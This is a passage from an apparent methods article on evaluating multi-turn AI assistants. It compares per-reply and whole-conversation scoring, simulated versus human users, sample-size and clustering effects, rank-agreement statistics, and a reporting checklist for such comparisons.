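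The choice of judges may partly explain these inflated scores. The same two models had supplied the training reward, so both trained assistants had learned to write replies that those models score highly. Suh and colleagues therefore also used WildBench, a test with other judges and fixed contexts in which the assistant writes only the last reply. There the assistant trained with the prompted simulator won 55.4% of comparisons with the untrained one, and the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat it 63.9% of the time. In this case, scoring single replies on fixed contexts matched people's judgments more closely than scoring whole conversations with the prompted simulator.

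When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, the assistant trained with it increased its lead as conversations got longer. Its lead stayed about the same with a prompted simulator that started from real opening messages.

The human test covered only the simplest prompted simulator. Giving the prompted simulator real opening messages and varied personas produced better assistants on WildBench, but the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator still beat the best of them 58.5% of the time. WildBench may somewhat favour that assistant, because the benchmark's tasks also come from WildChat. A larger prompted simulator brought no significant gain, while a larger fine-tuned simulator produced a better assistant.

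*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* later found a smaller advantage for fine-tuned simulators over prompted ones. It trained an even smaller assistant in conversations with a simulated user, played by either a prompted or a fine-tuned version of a four-billion-parameter model, and started every conversation with a real opening message. When the same outside judge supplied the reward, the share of WildBench requirements that the assistant met rose from 28.8% before training to 39.8% with the prompted simulator and 40.6% with the fine-tuned one, but no people tested these assistants.

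## Errors in comparing the two levels

In the tests by Suh and colleagues, scores for single replies on WildBench matched people's preferences better than scores for whole conversations with a prompted simulator. The two tests also had different tasks, histories and judges, so the result does not show that scoring replies works better. Many comparisons of the two levels have the same weakness. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020) describes the usual choice as between "static" tests, in which outside readers typically rate one reply to a fixed context, and "interactive" tests, in which the person who had the conversation judges it. Switching from one to the other changes the history, the judge and often the level at the same time.

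### Changing one thing at a time

A crossed design avoids this. Suppose a tester wants to compare two booking assistants, A and B. The tasks, the judge, the judge's instructions and the scale stay the same throughout. For the fixed histories, a third assistant works through every task once with a person and once with a simulated user, and the tester cuts off each conversation after the user's sixth message. For the live histories, A and B work through the same tasks from the start.

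| | Person as user | Simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed history | A and B answer the sixth message of a person who was talking to the third assistant | A and B answer the sixth message of a simulated user who was talking to the third assistant |
| Live history | A and B each hold whole conversations with people | A and B each hold whole conversations with simulated users |

The judge rates the sixth reply in all four conditions. Comparing the rows shows the effect of the history, and comparing the columns shows the effect of the partner. In the live conditions, the judge also rates every other reply and, in a separate session, the whole conversation. The difference between these ratings shows the effect of the scoring level. The simulator must not reword the tasks, as it did with some of the sharded problems, because then the task would change along with the partner.

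A tester choosing between assistants A and B needs to know whether A's lead changes between conditions. The difference between two leads has about twice the variance of one lead, so detecting a change as large as the lead itself takes about twice as many conversations in each condition. The tester also has to decide beforehand what to do with conversations that end before the sixth reply. If A finishes easy bookings in four turns and the tester drops these, A is scored only on its difficult conversations.

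The choice of fixed history can also affect the result. In *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) took five real conversations with a chatbot playing a fictional character and rewrote the character's replies in two versions, one specific and natural, the other generic and repetitive. They left the user's messages and the plot unchanged. Four models then continued both versions. GPT-5.1 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by 0.37 points on a five-point scale after the good history and by 0.84 after the poor one.

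The history that the judge saw also affected the scores. Replies that models wrote after the poor history averaged 4.30 when the judge saw that history, but 3.85 when it saw the good one. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the sharper contrast.

Zhu and colleagues also had one judge, GPT-5.5, score live conversations at both levels. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores, calculated from the published averages for all 16 models, is 0.93. GPT-5.4 had the best single replies and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the best whole conversations, and the paper presents this difference as a mismatch between two abilities. The change of leader may depend on the judge, because two other judges agreed with GPT-5.5 less about whole conversations (0.70 and 0.53) than about single replies (0.89 and 0.84).

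*PRISM-X* comes close to the crossed design for live histories. Its 530 participants compared four versions of the open model Llama. They first chose the best of four replies to their opening message, then talked to all four versions for at least two minutes and ranked them. Both steps produced the same order. The leading version's odds of coming first were 1.46 times the original model's after one reply and 1.7 times after the conversation. The conversation therefore changed the result little in this study, though people who had already picked a favourite may have stayed with it.

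The study also separated the effect of using GPT-4o as the judge from that of using it as the conversation partner. GPT-4o, playing each participant, either ranked the participant's own conversations or held new ones and ranked those. Its rankings correlated with the participants' rankings at an average of 0.22 in the first case and 0.11 in the second. Participants' rankings correlated at 0.57 with the ratings they gave in the same session, so most of the loss came from GPT-4o's judging rather than its simulated conversations. GPT-4o also had a strong order bias. After its own conversations, it ranked the model listed first as the best 44.9% of the time and the one listed last as the best only 7.2% of the time.

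Giving every system the same partners, as Sato and colleagues did with outside chatbots, may not make the comparison fair when the partner is a language model. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, give the example of a simulated 30-year-old man who talks to two health coaches. If one coach uses technical terms, the model may play a serious athlete, and if the other speaks more generally, it may play someone less active. A difference in satisfaction could then come from the coaches or from the difference between their clients.

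Lin and colleagues suggest asking the simulated user about things that no assistant could change, such as citizenship or race. If the answers differ between systems by more than chance, the simulated users have drifted apart. They tested this with assistants told to praise or criticise the same book or film, and found drift in most of the models they tested. Two versions of an ordinary assistant would probably cause less drift. Adding task-relevant details to the persona often reduced it, but in a related survey experiment, general details such as income and region sometimes increased it.

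### A wider gap with no more information

Whole conversations can look like the more sensitive test because they widen the gap between systems, as with the two whose replies were sound 98% and 95% of the time. To check, one can calculate how much data each test needs. If A and B pass with probabilities *p*_A and *p*_B, the number of independent results needed per system is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [*p*_A(1 − *p*_A) + *p*_B(1 − *p*_B)] / (*p*_A − *p*_B)²

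The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at 5% significance, and the 0.84 from 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, uses the same kind of approximation.

| Turns per conversation | Conversations that pass, A and B | Conversations needed per system | Replies they contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% and 95% | about 585 | about 585 |
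| 5 | 90% and 77% | 122 | 610 |
| 10 | 82% and 60% | 65 | 650 |
| 30 | 55% and 21% | 30 | 900 |

Scoring ten-turn conversations takes 65 judgments per system, compared with 585 for single replies, but the systems have to write slightly more text. With thirty-turn conversations, they have to write about 50% more than in the single-reply test. Needing fewer judgments saves money if each one is expensive, but it may save little time, because someone who judges a ten-turn conversation still has to read all ten replies.

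The calculation assumes that each system has the same chance of a fault at every turn, that faults are independent, that one fault fails the conversation, and that the judge makes no mistakes. It also treats the results as approximately normal, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against with fewer than a few hundred data points. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, would require about 75 conversations or 650 single replies, so the comparison between the two methods hardly changes.

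A tester can reduce all these numbers by giving both systems the same tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference between two models on each question and averaging the differences, which partly cancels variation in difficulty. If the systems' scores on the same task correlate at 0.5, this halves the variance of the comparison. Selecting turns to raise a win rate, as Smith and colleagues did, widens the gap without reducing the variance in this way.

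Simulated conversations cost little, so a tester can also run more of them. In an example from *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026), increasing the sample from 100 to 1,000 raises statistical power from about 52% to over 99.9%. But this is the power to detect a difference in scores with simulated users. If the simulator is biased towards B by two points, a large enough sample will make that bias statistically significant too.

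### Ten replies from one conversation

The 585 single replies have to be independent, for instance one from each of 585 conversations. Ten replies from one conversation share a user, a task and a history, so they contain less information than ten replies from different conversations. The *design effect* measures the loss:

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of replies per conversation and *ρ* is the correlation between the scores of two replies from the same conversation. With ten replies and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the average score has 2.8 times the variance it would have if the replies were independent. The 650 replies from 65 conversations give an average only as precise as one from about 232 independent replies. The tester needs about 1,640 replies from 164 conversations to tell A from B by averaging reply scores.

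Clustering also affects the score for whole conversations. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends a beta-binomial model for clustered results, in which the failure rate varies between clusters. Under this model, with a correlation of 0.2, about 90% of A's ten-turn conversations and 76% of B's pass. The gap shrinks from 22 points to 14, and the tester needs about 116 conversations instead of 65.

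That is still fewer than the 164 needed for averaged reply scores. When faults were independent, averaging all ten replies was slightly more efficient, needing 59 conversations rather than 65. Clustering reverses this because a few conversations full of faults make the average vary more, while a pass-or-fail score counts each of those conversations as a single failure. Whole-conversation scoring can therefore be more sensitive for the same amount of text because faults cluster, not because the gap is wider.

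The effect of clustering varies a lot in practice. In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, Schessl (2026) analysed 202 conversations between people and chatbots, containing 11,639 exchanges. Treating each exchange as independent, Schessl found 65 statistically significant associations between measurements and labels of single turns, such as whether a reply was manipulative. Schessl then repeatedly drew whole conversations at random, with replacement, and recalculated each association. Only 35 of the 65 remained significant.

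One of the four users had supplied 79% of the exchanges, so this result may not be typical. In three public collections of conversations between people, only one of 53 significant associations was lost. Labels in those collections did not tend to persist from one turn to the next, and there were many more conversations. A tester cannot know in advance which case applies, and resampling conversations takes almost no extra work.

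Other results can cluster too. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error. In dialogue tests, conversations may share a task or a participant. Repeated ratings from one language model add especially little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that on one benchmark, ten ratings of the same item by the same model gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

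### Rank agreement over a few systems

A correlation between two rankings can look impressive even when it comes from very few systems. Kendall's tau compares the order of every pair:

*τ* = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.66 means that the two methods order 83% of pairs the same way.

*AUTOSIM* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) reports this value for AutoSim, a simulated user of conversational search, in which people look for information over several messages. AutoSim rated the passages that 12 search systems found, and the reference ranking came from relevance judgments by NIST, the US standards institute. The 95% interval for tau runs from 0.30 to 0.90, so AutoSim might agree with the reference on 65% to 95% of pairs of systems.

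The 12 systems covered a wide range of quality, which makes agreement easier, as it did in EIBench. Among the six closest in quality, tau fell to 0.33, meaning that 10 of 15 pairs were in the same order, which could easily be chance. On a newer set of conversations, tau was 0.91 for all 12 systems and 0.87 for the six closest, so AutoSim could separate similar systems on the newer set but not reliably on the older one.

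With only four systems, even perfect agreement is weak evidence. In *PRISM-X*, the ranking of the four Llama versions from simulated conversations matched the human ranking, but a random ranking would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching. Formal tests can also mislead with few systems. *GYROval* (2026) warns that with 11 to 20 models, tests designed for a 5% false alarm rate may have a rate of 8 to 12%. The human ranking also has sampling error, so a high correlation may partly be luck, as *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) points out.

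Scores can also be badly wrong even when rank agreement is good. Zerhoudi and colleagues had simulated users write search queries for the newer set and compared the results with those from real users' queries. On a scale from 0 to 1, a search system scored about 0.15 with queries from a prompted simulator and 0.02 with real ones. When the real user's query found nothing relevant, the simulated user's query found something 57% of the time. A developer who required a score of 0.05 would have released a system that failed most real users. With a simulator fine-tuned on real messages, the score was 0.03.

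AutoSim rates search results message by message, so its rankings are evidence about simulated users, not about the value of scoring whole conversations.

### Choosing the referee

To find out which method detects real differences, a tester needs a third measure to establish which differences are real. Many studies use people's ratings of whole conversations. This favours other conversation-level scores, which cover the same material and are often based on similar questions. Using ratings of single replies would likewise favour reply-level scores.

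One result in *PRISM-X* depends on whether models are compared by people's ratings or by their behaviour. People rated a version of Llama fine-tuned on the pooled preferences of many users 4.3 points out of 100 higher than the original, and said they would pay 33 cents a week more for it. But they did not turn to it first more often or write more to it. Across all four versions, explicit preferences and behaviour agreed on the best one only about 30 to 39% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance. High ratings may also reflect the wrong qualities, since people gave higher scores to more sycophantic replies, even after the researchers accounted for length.

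Ratings by an outside judge can differ from the user's own. In *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 rate replies for general quality, then looked at pairs of replies from the same conversation that the user had rated differently. GPT-5.5 ranked the two replies in the same order as the user 48% of the time, no better than chance. This rose to 61% when it was given a description of that user's preferences and the user's next message. These figures come from only five users, all talking to the same model, but they suggest that a user's reaction contains information that the reply alone does not.

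User outcomes, such as whether a traveller has the right flight, do not depend on a rater's taste. But if the conversation-level score is itself a check of the booking database, it will automatically agree with an outcome measured by the same check. The outcome should come from a separate source, such as whether real customers later had to correct their bookings. Outcomes also do not capture rude or tiring service that gets the job done.

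Later behaviour, such as returning to the assistant or reopening a complaint, can be measured without asking people for their opinion. It does not favour either level by design, but it is often ambiguous. People may write more because an assistant is interesting or because it keeps misunderstanding them, and they may return because it is useful or because they have become dependent on it. *PRISM-X* measured behaviour only within the experiment, so it could not show whether people would have come back.

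One way to compare the two methods is to copy an assistant and give the copy a deliberate fault, so the tester knows in advance which version is worse. The type of fault can still decide which method looks better. A false fact in 5% of replies is easier to catch by scoring single replies, while forgetting what the user said four turns earlier is easier to catch by scoring simulated conversations. A fair test therefore needs both types of fault, each mild enough that neither method catches it every time.

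Planting known faults can also reveal a score that moves in the wrong direction, as it did when Zhou and colleagues planted faults in simulated users. But a score that detects planted faults may still miss faults that nobody thought to plant, so it makes sense to combine this test with checks against outcomes or later behaviour and to report where the results disagree.

### A reporting checklist

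A comparison of reply-level and conversation-level scores should report:

- the history, partner, judge and scale for each method, including the models and instructions behind any simulator or language-model judge
- how much of the conversation the judge saw
- the rule for turning a conversation into a score, and whether the testers fixed it before seeing results
- the number of systems, tasks, participants, conversations and replies
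- intervals that treat whole conversations as the unit, or tasks or participants where conversations share them
- how often the simulator changed the task, and whether its answers to unrelated personal questions differed between systems
- for rankings, the share of pairs in the same order, with an interval and a separate figure for the closest systems
- success rates with simulated users next to those with people
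- the referee, and which method it is likely to favour
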